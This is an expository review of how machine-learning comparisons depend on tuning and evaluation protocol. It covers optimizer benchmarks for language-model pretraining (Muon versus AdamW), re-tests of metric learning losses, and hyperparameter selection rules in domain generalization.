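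A full search in every setting would have taken too much compute, so in the larger settings Wen and colleagues retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or data. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted those values with a fitted formula. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the losses from the predicted and searched values differed by less than 0.003.

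No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the speedup from Muon and similar methods fell from as much as 1.4× on the smallest models to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speedup no longer improved accuracy on ten standard tasks. After the longest training runs, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent and Muon 66.98. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. Muon also lost its lead over other new optimizers as the training data grew. SOAP, which rotates the gradient matrix before applying Adam's rule to it, was ahead of Muon at eight times the Chinchilla ratio.

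Even similar optimizers needed different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a simplified relative of Adam, and about 0.1 for AdamW. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (Southworth, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in image classification. On plant photographs with many rare species, Muon's accuracy, averaged over species, was 21.4 points higher than AdamW's when both trained on images heavily distorted in the same way. The lead was 8.8 points when each used the image treatment that suited it best.

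The ranking of two optimizers can also depend on when their losses are compared. Loss falls sharply when the learning rate decreases near the end of a run, and the two loss curves can cross several times during this phase. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

### A parallel benchmark with different winners

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published an equally large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which ranked the optimizers differently. They trained about 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters. At that size, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly outperformed every other optimizer tested, including Muon. AdEMAMix and MARS both modify AdamW to make better use of noisy gradients. AdEMAMix, for instance, adds a second running average of past gradients with a much longer memory.

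Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning on small models with batches of roughly 16,000 to 260,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000 tokens per batch. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favors methods that average out the noise. Hardware may have influenced the choice of batch size. Wen and colleagues had 128 of Google's TPU chips, which small batches would have left partly idle, and they believe Semenov and colleagues mainly used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs).

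Batch size cannot explain the result at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used a million tokens per batch. Their learning rates, partly carried over from smaller models, were between 0.001 and 0.002, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters. Stopping at 0.002 may have held Muon back. Semenov and colleagues also tried nothing above 0.002 in a learning-rate sweep on a model with 124 million parameters, and both SOAP and Muon with weight decay did best at that value, so a higher rate might have done better still.

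The experiments by Semenov and colleagues also show how much an optimizer's results depend on details that readers rarely notice. Muon's original version applied no weight decay to the hidden matrices, and adding it greatly improved the results at every model size. SOAP's inventors had reported that it beat AdamW, using very weak weight decay and a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its peak. AdamW outperformed SOAP when Semenov and colleagues used stronger weight decay, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak and dropped an extra term from the loss.

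### Weight decay and the shrinking gain

Three months later, Qiu and colleagues challenged the finding that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. They argued that the advantage shrank because of how researchers chose settings for models too large to tune.

The best settings depend on a model's width, which determines the size of its matrices. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of this fraction is inversely proportional to width. AdamW's best learning rate falls with width at about the same rate, so a constant λ works well for it. Muon's best learning rate for hidden matrices hardly changes with width, so a constant λ shrinks the weights too much in wide models.

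Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate and weight decay using rules suited to that optimizer. Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings using a rule that works for AdamW, the advantage fell below 1.1× at the largest size. Wen and colleagues had retuned Muon's learning rate on larger models but not its weight decay, because they had not identified it as sensitive to scale in their test. Poorly scaled settings could therefore explain their result too.

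*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, similarly connects the shrinking gain to constant weight decay and proposes a replacement called Hyperball. Current language models rescale the signals between layers, so their output depends mostly on each weight matrix's direction (the relative sizes of its entries) and little on its length (their overall scale). A step of a given length turns a long matrix less than a short one, and matrices tend to grow during training. Weight decay stops the growth at a length roughly proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. At that length, the angle of each step depends mainly on the product ηλ. In one test, two AdamW runs with the same product, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, had nearly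 identical loss curves, although the matrices examined were about twice as long in the second run.

Hyperball fixes the length directly. Let R be the matrix's initial length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), u_t the step that AdamW or Muon proposes, and N(X) the matrix X rescaled to length 1. The update is

W_{t+1} = R · N(W_t − ηR · N(u_t))

With Hyperball, the learning rate sets the angle, and weight decay is no longer needed for these matrices. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for Muon with ordinary weight decay, and its lead grew with longer training. In an 8-billion-parameter run, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand.

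Hyperball also helps Adam. In a public benchmark that counts the steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed loss, AdamW took 5,625 steps and Adam with Hyperball took 4,875. Muon took 3,325 steps both with and without Hyperball, though its loss was slightly lower with Hyperball. Comparing Muon with Hyperball to ordinary AdamW therefore mixes two changes, and Adam with Hyperball is the fairer baseline for judging Muon alone. The same caution applies to *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), where a related technique raised Muon's compute saving from 1.55× to 2.01×, both measured against AdamW without that technique.

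### Equal data and equal time

All of these speedups are measured in tokens or in the model's own arithmetic, so they leave out the time Muon spends on Newton–Schulz iteration. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a method that uses 20 percent fewer tokens but makes each step 5 percent slower. Training takes 0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84 of the original time, so the method is still faster overall, but it would be slower if each step took long enough.

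In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues measured both quantities in the same runs. They used two small language models and two image classifiers. One classifier trained on classes of equal size, and the other on data whose largest class had about a hundred times as many examples as its smallest. For each workload, they tried 23 configurations of each optimizer in short runs with one seed and chose each optimizer's configuration with the lowest average validation loss over the run. They then trained the chosen configurations in full with five new seeds. Within each of the 20 resulting pairs, the AdamW and Muon runs used the same initial weights and data order. The researchers fixed all choices before looking at the test sets.

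Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs when both used the same amount of data. The average reductions were 4.8 and 7.0 percent on the language models, and 11.5 and 26.0 percent on images. When Akhtar and colleagues compared validation loss at equal training time, AdamW won on language. The table gives the lead in average validation loss over the run.

| Workload | Lead at equal data | Lead at equal time | Muon's training speed (AdamW = 1) |
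|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon, 3.25% | AdamW, 6.96% | 0.38 |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon, 4.46% | AdamW, 3.38% | 0.47 |
| Images, equally common classes | Muon, 16.98% | Muon, 19.68% | 0.34 |
| Images, many rare classes | Muon, 22.44% | Muon, 22.31% | 0.41 |

Muon's update took 56 to 70 percent of training time, compared with 6 to 9 percent for AdamW's. On images, Muon still won because models trained with it learned much more from each example.

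The equal-time result on language probably understates Muon's performance. Both optimizers ran for 5,000 steps, but when AdamW finished, Muon had completed less than half of its run and its learning rate was still high. A Muon run scheduled for the shorter time would have lowered its learning rate by then, which usually reduces the loss considerably. On the larger language model, AdamW's lead at that point was only 0.73 percent, and the confidence interval narrowly included zero.

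Akhtar and colleagues also estimated the effect of less tuning by drawing configurations at random from the 23 they had already tried. They measured *regret*, the percentage by which the best configuration drawn falls short of the best in that optimizer's whole pool.

| Configurations drawn | Expected regret, AdamW | Expected regret, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
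| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon can still win despite its higher regret, because its best configuration is better than AdamW's. A rough calculation for the language models combines these regret averages over all four workloads with Muon's lead at equal data. If AdamW's best configuration has an average loss of 100, Muon's has about 96. The expected loss from one random draw is then 107.5 for AdamW and 109.3 for Muon, while the best of five draws gives 100.4 and 97.8. On these assumptions, AdamW is the better choice for someone who can try only one configuration, and Muon is better for someone who can try five. The figures also depend on which configurations were in the pools, and a narrower range around good values would have reduced Muon's regret.

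The benchmark is carefully controlled but small. It used a single A100 GPU and Muon's reference code, which is not optimized for speed. In both "Muon" language models, AdamW updated more than half the parameters. Using three rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five cut the larger language model's training time by 22 percent and raised its average loss by only 0.74 percent, though the researchers tried this with only one seed.

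Muon's extra computation also depends strongly on scale. For a square matrix of width n, a batch of T tokens and k rounds of iteration, the extra arithmetic is about kn/T of that needed to compute the gradient. The larger language model in the benchmark had a width of 384 and used 4,096 tokens per step, so five rounds add about 47 percent for each such matrix. With a width of 4,096, 25 million tokens and 16 rounds, the figure is about 0.3 percent. These estimates leave out the time spent moving matrices between processors, but they explain why a slowdown on a small model is a poor guide to the slowdown on a large one. Better code or larger matrices can reduce the slowdown even on one processor. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measured a slowdown of at most 1.2× when training all the weights of an image model on a single GPU.

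### Results at larger scale

The values in the last calculation come from *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026), which compared the optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token), trained on one to three trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same batch size, and on the 72-billion-parameter model it did so even with batches twice as large as AdamW's. AdamW did worse as the batch grew. Batch size thus affects the comparison between Muon and AdamW much as it affected the one between Adam and SGD.

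Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates by making Muon's steps the same average size as AdamW's, rather than tuning each optimizer separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this transfer method incorrect for scaling across model widths. If the transferred learning rates were wrong for Muon, its win is more convincing, as it would be if Muon had won with a smaller tuning budget. Muon's advantage was less consistent on downstream tasks than in the loss curves. On the largest model, Muon averaged 63.5 percent on coding tasks and AdamW 59.0, but AdamW led on mathematics by 84.0 to 80.8.

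These runs are evidence against the 2025 prediction that Muon would fall behind at around 7 billion parameters, but they do not test it directly because the prediction was for a different model design and far less data per parameter.

Several companies have adopted Muon. According to *MuonAll* (2025), a team trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens after adding weight decay to Muon and adjusting its step size. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a notable early example of a major model trained with a variant of Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Adoption shows that Muon works reliably at this scale and that experienced teams expect it to help, but it does not measure the gain, because a company seldom trains the same large model twice to compare optimizers.

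### After fine-tuning

Most pretrained models go through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The optimizer that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026), with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Because fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining, they varied the fine-tuning settings and compared the best available combinations of loss on the new task and loss on the original kind of text.

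Li and colleagues found that Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data they tested. After fine-tuning, the models pretrained with Muon were better only when they had seen little pretraining data. With enough data, the models pretrained with AdamW learned the new task better and forgot less. On a dataset of mathematical questions, this reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at only 10 for the largest. It also occurred when the pretraining hyperparameters were chosen by the result after fine-tuning, so choosing them by pretraining loss does not explain it.

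They propose that Muon's models become more sensitive to disturbance, relative to AdamW's, as the data grows. They measured the gap between a model's score for the correct token and its average score for the wrong ones, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. Muon's ratio was higher than AdamW's with little data but lower with a lot of data, in line with the fine-tuning results. The supporting proof is narrower because it covers one training step in a simple model of memory and compares Muon with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

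The reversal came earlier in larger models, but the largest model in the study had 600 million parameters, and the point of reversal varied with the fine-tuning dataset. Extending the trend to models a hundred times larger is therefore as risky as the earlier extrapolation of pretraining loss to 7 billion parameters. If the trend did hold, AdamW would be the better choice for most large models meant for fine-tuning, since companies usually train them on far more than 10 tokens per parameter.

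## Metric learning and the missing validation set

In metric learning, the competing methods are usually loss functions rather than optimizers. A network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, and training moves the embeddings of similar images together and those of different images apart. A shop can then match photographs of the same product by finding the nearest embeddings. Papers from 2016 to 2019 introduced many new losses and reported steadily rising accuracy. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-tested thirteen losses under one protocol and found that the newest were at best slightly better than two from 2006.

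### The contrastive and triplet losses

The *contrastive loss* works on pairs of images. Let d_p be the distance between two embeddings of the same class, d_n the distance between two of different classes, and [x]₊ the larger of x and 0. The loss is

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

It pulls images of the same class to within a distance m_pos, often 0, and pushes images of different classes at least m_neg apart. The *triplet loss* compares an anchor image with one image of its own class, at distance d_ap, and one of another class, at distance d_an:

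L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The loss is zero once the image of the other class is farther away than the matching one by at least the margin m. Suppose the matching image is at distance d_ap = 0.5 and the image of the other class is at d_an = 0.9. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.6, so training keeps adjusting the distances even though the matching image is already closer.

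Many newer losses refine these two. Another group, the classification losses, learns a reference vector for each training class and discards it after training. This group includes CosFace and ArcFace, both from face recognition.

Researchers usually compare losses on three datasets: CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (about 120,000 photographs of 22,634 products). They train on the first half of the classes and test on the second half, so every test image belongs to a class the network did not train on. The usual score is the share of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class.

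### Where the published gains came from

Earlier papers often compared losses on different networks. These networks are pretrained on ImageNet, and some already match images better than others before any metric learning. On CUB200, Musgrave and colleagues measured 41.1 percent for GoogLeNet and 48.7 percent for ResNet50 with pretraining alone.

*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) shows how much the choice of network and embedding size could affect comparisons between losses. It lists published CUB200 scores of 63.6 for the margin loss, from 2017, with ResNet50 and 128-dimensional embeddings, and 45.4 for the older N-pairs loss, with GoogLeNet and 64-dimensional embeddings. When Fehérvári and colleagues ran both losses with 64-dimensional embeddings, the margin loss led by only 59.6 to 56.1 on ResNet50, and N-pairs led by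 53.7 to 51.3 on a third network, BN-Inception.

Some papers also left out details that affect the score. One 2019 paper did not mention that its code froze some of the network's parameters during training. The code's developers wrote in a comment that this added 2 points on CUB200.

The standard metric learning split has a training half and a test half but no validation set. According to Musgrave and colleagues, most papers reported the best test score from regular checks during training and used hyperparameters tuned on the test set. This *test-set feedback* adds selection bias to every reported score, and it favors a new method when the baseline's score is taken from an older paper without further tuning.

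Nobody has measured how much of the published progress came from test-set feedback, because the re-test corrected several flaws at once. But tuning on the test set raised scores only a little in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, so it is unlikely to explain the large gains in the metric learning literature. Weak baselines better explain the largest gains.

Many papers reported that their loss more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, or beat the triplet loss by nearly 50 percent. The low baseline scores behind these claims seem to come partly from *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015). For the contrastive loss, the paper split each batch of 128 images into 64 separate pairs, although 128 images can form 8,128 pairs. For the triplet loss, it split 120 images into 40 triplets. Its own loss compared images across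 the whole batch.

That paper's main idea was to make full use of the batch, so the comparison did measure something real. But the contrastive and triplet losses can also use all the pairs or triplets in a batch. Later papers mostly copied the low scores instead of reimplementing the old losses.

Musgrave and colleagues also criticize the margin of 1 that Song and colleagues used for the triplet loss, since the best value tends to be around 0.1. This objection is less secure, because the value of 0.1 applies to embeddings rescaled to length 1, which can never be more than 2 apart. According to Fehérvári and colleagues, the 2015 method did not rescale its embeddings. If its triplet baseline didn't either, the network could have met a margin of 1 simply by making all the embeddings longer.

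### The re-test

Musgrave and colleagues gave every loss the same BN-Inception network, image processing and embedding size. They tuned each loss's own hyperparameters with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration. Each round used four-fold cross-validation within the training half. On CUB200, they divided the 100 training species into four groups of 25 and trained four models, each on three groups, with a different group held out for validation. Because the validation species were new to the network, validation resembled the real task. With four models per round, tuning one loss on one dataset required training 200 models.

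They then ran the best configuration ten times and tested the checkpoints that had scored highest on validation data. The table gives the average test scores, in percent, for seven of the losses. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 0.1 to 0.5 points on either side of the averages.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
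| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

These scores were computed by joining the embeddings of the four cross-validation models, so they are higher than a single model would get. On CUB200, single models trained with the contrastive loss averaged 59.7.

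The contrastive loss scored highest on CUB200. Without FastAP, which Musgrave and colleagues also left out of their summary, the newer losses averaged 3 percent below the contrastive loss on CUB200 and 2 percent above it on Cars196 and SOP. They were 3 to 5 percent better than the triplet loss. These differences were far smaller than the claimed gains of 50 or 100 percent.

Some differences between losses remained. On Cars196, CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points, far more than the confidence intervals could explain, and made about a fifth fewer errors. On SOP, all five classification losses scored higher than every other loss. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that the newest losses were marginally better than the classic ones and sometimes on par with them. That is a fair summary of the average, but it understates these two results.

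*A Metric Learning Reality Check* also argues for a different score, MAP@R. The usual score gives an image full credit if its nearest neighbor is in the same class, even if every other nearby image is wrong. MAP@R is computed over the R nearest neighbors, where R is the number of other images in the class, and gives more credit when correct images rank higher. On CUB200, CosFace had a slightly higher MAP@R than the contrastive loss, 26.7 to 26.5, but the intervals overlap.

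### Batch size and learning rate

The re-test used batches of 32 images, which was a poor choice for FastAP. This loss uses the ranking within a batch to estimate how well the whole database would be ranked. With four images per class in a batch, each image has only three correct matches to rank. FastAP had the lowest score on CUB200. When Musgrave and colleagues repeated that experiment with batches of 256, FastAP did about as well as the other losses, whose results hardly changed.

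That check may have missed a wider effect of batch size. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) compared twelve losses at many batch sizes, using a validation set and three seeds. Classification losses did well even with very small batches, while pair and triplet losses improved as the batch grew and overtook them at around 256 to 512 images. On CUB200 and Cars196, the choice of loss mattered little and the results were noisy, so a test on CUB200 alone was unlikely to reveal the pattern. The lead of the classification losses on SOP in 2020 may therefore be partly due to the small batch size.

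The 2020 study also trained the network with RMSprop at a learning rate of one millionth for every loss, based on a few preliminary experiments. It tuned the learning rate only for the loss's own parameters, such as the class vectors of ArcFace. Berton and colleagues found that the class vectors need a learning rate of about 1, and that using one millionth for them often lowered MAP@R by more than 10 percent. They also found that one millionth was a good rate for the network on average, but that a wrong rate gave very poor results. Some losses may still need a different rate, so, as with the optimizers, a shared setting is not necessarily neutral.

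### Choosing the triplets

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison at the same time in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They trained ResNet50 with Adam at a fixed learning rate, tuned each loss with small grid searches around its published values, and averaged five runs. They reached a similar conclusion, that the losses performed much more alike than the literature suggested.

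But they varied how triplets are chosen from a batch, which Musgrave and colleagues did not. On Cars196, the same triplet loss scored 70.6 with random triplets and 79.1 with a method that spreads its choices over near and distant images, almost matching ArcFace's 79.2. The 8.5-point gain from better selection is more than twice CosFace's lead over the contrastive loss in Musgrave and colleagues' study. That study tested the triplet loss without any such selection method, so its weak results are little evidence of how good the loss can be.

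The two studies disagree about which losses are best. Roth and colleagues found the margin loss to be one of the two strongest overall. It scored 78.4 on SOP, against 77.7 for ArcFace. In the other study it came last on SOP, more than 5 points behind ArcFace. Roth and colleagues paired it with the distance-based selection method and ran it on ResNet50, the network on which Fehérvári and colleagues had seen it improve by 8 points, and either choice could explain the different results.

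The same results weaken an earlier verdict on the triplet loss. Fehérvári and colleagues had called further comparisons with "semi-hard" triplets obsolete and unnecessary because this baseline did worst in their tests. Semi-hard selection picks images of another class that are only slightly farther from the anchor than the matching image is. It scored 72.5 on Cars196 in the experiments by Roth and colleagues, 6.6 points below distance-based selection. Much of the baseline's weakness therefore came from how the triplets were selected, not from the loss.

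### Larger batches and stronger networks

Patel, Tolias and Matas (2021) responded directly to the small fixed batch in *Recall@k Surrogate Loss with Large Batches and Similarity Mixup*. Their loss approximates the retrieval score and needs a large batch to do so accurately, so they could not use the 2020 protocol. They used batches of 4,000 images on most datasets. To avoid test-set feedback, they tuned on half of the training classes, validated on the other half, and then trained once on all of them.

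On SOP, the paper's loss scored 82.8 with larger batches than those used for Smooth-AP, a similar loss that scored 80.3 when retrained in the same pipeline with batches of 384. With batches of 384, the paper's loss scored 81.2, so the larger batch accounts for 1.6 points of the 2.5-point gap and the loss for at most 0.9. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and it takes most of the other rivals' scores from the original publications.

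Three years later, test-set tuning was still common. Of the methods that Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024) compared in *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning*, they knew of only one besides their own that had been tuned on separate validation classes. They also showed that the choice of pretrained network now mattered more than most choices of loss. Their loss reached 88.2 percent on Cars196 with ResNet50, and 97.2 percent with a large network pretrained on a far bigger image collection. They consider several of the benchmarks nearly solved. Berton and colleagues found that one such large pretrained network did about as well on CUB200 without metric learning as with it. Small differences between losses on these datasets are now weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

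The old problems persist in work from 2026. *CouCE* (2026) introduces a new method and compares it with a rival whose published results all used BN-Inception. When CouCE's developers moved the rival to ResNet50, its scores were consistently lower. A reader cannot tell whether the rival works poorly with ResNet50 or needed more tuning there.

*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven losses on a frozen network and concluded that none was best everywhere. The paper gives the margin for the contrastive and triplet losses as 1.0, with embeddings of length 1, but also calls 2.0 a stable default. Its text names the contrastive loss as best on CIFAR-10 and the triplet loss as best on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but in its table other losses lead by 0.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. It reports no confidence intervals, so neither ranking is good evidence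 of which loss is better.

*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of recognizing individual jaguars in photographs, is more careful. For each of its main trained methods, it lists the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which is always based on validation data, along with the three seeds and the mean and spread of the test scores. The rules differ somewhat between methods, but readers can judge whether the differences matter.

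## Domain generalization and the choice of validation data

Most metric learning researchers didn't set aside classes for validation, though they could have. In domain generalization, it isn't clear which data to set aside. Researchers train a model on several kinds of data, called *domains*, so that it works on a domain that wasn't in its training data. For example, a hospital might want to use a model trained on scans from other hospitals. PACS, a common research example, contains 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A model might be trained on the first three and tested on sketches.

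Normally a validation set resembles the test set, so a configuration that does well on one will probably do well on the other. When the test domain is sketches, validation pictures from the three training domains show little about how a configuration will do on it, but validating on sketches would reveal the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) pointed out that earlier papers dealt with this in different ways, and some did not describe how they chose hyperparameters at all.

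### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that compares methods under three rules for choosing a configuration. The test domain might be sketches, for example.

Under *training-domain validation*, researchers hold back a fifth of the photographs, art and cartoons and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back pictures. This makes sense if the test domain is similar to the training domains.

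Under *leave-one-domain-out validation*, researchers train three models with each configuration, each on two of the three training domains, and score each model on the remaining one. They choose the configuration with the best average score and use it to train a final model on all three domains. This imitates the real task, but it works only if the test domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as those differ from each other.

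Under the *oracle* rule, researchers choose the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-back sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmarking method, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. They allowed one evaluation on the sketches per configuration, after the last training step.

The baseline is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary form of training, which pools the pictures from all training domains and minimizes the average error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight methods that use the domain labels, on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random configurations. They repeated the entire study three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars reflect luck in the search as well as in training. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

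### How the rules changed the results

The table shows average test accuracy, in percent, for six of the nine methods.

| Method | What it does | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Ordinary training on pooled data | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across domains | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions with a different measure | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
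| Mixup | Trains on blends of pictures from different domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | Trains the features to hide which domain a picture came from | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

ERM's average varied by 5.1 points between rules, but no method beat ERM by more than 0.9 points under the same rule. Even the lowest oracle score among the nine methods, DANN's, was a point above the best score under training-domain validation, CORAL's 67.2. A paper could therefore have made any of the nine the winner by tuning it on the test domain and the baselines on the training domains.

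The ranking of the methods also changed. CORAL came first under training-domain validation, and MMD came first under the other two rules. IRM rose from eighth place to second under the oracle.

Much of this comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in two colors. The shape of a digit predicts its label 75 percent of the time. Color predicts it 90 percent of the time in one domain, 80 percent in another and only 10 percent in the third. A model trained on the first two domains does best on their validation data by relying on color, and then fails on the third. IRM scored 51.8 percent on this dataset with training-domain validation and 70.2 with the oracle. ERM scored only 34.2 with leave-one-domain-out validation, which holds out one domain for testing and another for validation, so each model trains on a single domain and cannot learn that color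 is unreliable.

Without Colored MNIST, ERM averages 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 under the three rules, a range of 2 points instead of 5. CORAL then comes first under every rule, and IRM falls from second place to last place under the oracle. The top of the ranking therefore changes between rules only when the average includes Colored MNIST, a dataset designed to penalize reliance on color.

In the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen methods and 58,000 models. ERM's average accuracy was 66.6%, 63.2% and 68.7% under the three validation rules, and CORAL came first under all of them. They concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point, but their table shows CORAL ahead by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%) under leave-one-domain-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, though three repeats are too few to detect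 small improvements.

### Selection as part of the method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method without a selection rule is incomplete. Any such rule assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and the field is about choosing such assumptions well. A researcher who proposes a method should therefore also say how to choose its hyperparameters. Teja S and colleagues similarly demand that an optimizer come with a search distribution, but for a different reason. Unlike an optimizer's users, users of domain generalization methods cannot measure what they want to improve.

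This also changes the inclusion argument from the dispute over Adam. Many of the methods reduce to ERM when the weight of their extra term is zero, so perfect tuning would keep them from doing worse than ERM on the validation data, but not on the test domain. IRM's score of 70.2 on Colored MNIST shows that its training can produce a good model. But a user without test-domain data has no reliable way to find that model, so the score does not describe the performance they will get.

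*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the oracle as the more realistic rule, on the expectation that practitioners will check a model on at least a little target-domain data before deploying it. Many projects fit that description. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried an oracle with a small validation set and found the variance unacceptably high, so results from a larger set may be too optimistic for practitioners who have only a little target data. People with labeled target data can also train on it, which may help more than any of these methods.

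The gap between the oracle and the other rules suggests that a better rule could help. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to design one. He first measured how 64 configurations performed on every test domain of two image datasets. The configuration chosen by training-domain validation was on average 0.94 points worse than the best of the 64, and the one chosen by average leave-one-domain-out accuracy was 2.06 points worse. He then combined the two rules. The combined rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best training-domain validation scores, subtracts the standard deviation across domains from each one's leave-one-domain-out average, and chooses the configuration with the highest result.

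Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on two new datasets with 14 test domains. It scored 0.10 points higher than training-domain validation, with a 95 percent interval from −0.69 to 0.96, and did better on five domains and worse on nine. One possible reason is that leaving out a domain also changes the training problem. In a four-domain dataset, the compared models are trained on two domains and the final model on three. The study used one small pretrained network and short training runs, so it doesn't rule out better rules, but it shows why a selection rule needs to be tested on datasets that weren't used to design it.

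### Is ERM strong, or is the test too easy?

ERM's good results could depend on the datasets. In every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domains differ mainly in how the pictures look, so a drawn dog has the same label as a photographed one. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies cases where the relation between input and label differs between domains, and proves that pooled ERM is then worse than training that takes the domain into account. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that most of the datasets were realistic, since the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect and label cartoons.

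The pretrained network matters at least as much. Replacing an 18-layer network with the 50-layer ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by about 3.7 points, which helps explain why ERM beat older published scores. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that training only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 gave 67.9 percent accuracy on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, while training the entire network gave 65.5 percent. Much of the accuracy on that dataset therefore comes from pretraining on ImageNet, whose labeled photographs resemble some of the test domains. On the sketches in PACS, training only the last layer gave 45.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for the entire network.

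Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods using networks pretrained without labels. With ResNet-50, RSC, which suppresses the network's most active features during training, rose from seventh place to second and beat ERM by 2.2 points. Fishr, a newer method, fell from third to eighth. The pretraining may not be the only cause of these shifts, because the new comparison also used fewer trials and a different learning rate schedule. With a second type of network, second through seventh place were within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little.

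Freezing a network's pretrained layers can also create a gain that disappears when the whole network is trained, as it normally is. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets with those layers frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network, with PACS photographs as the test domain, their method scored 95.0 and ERM scored 95.1.

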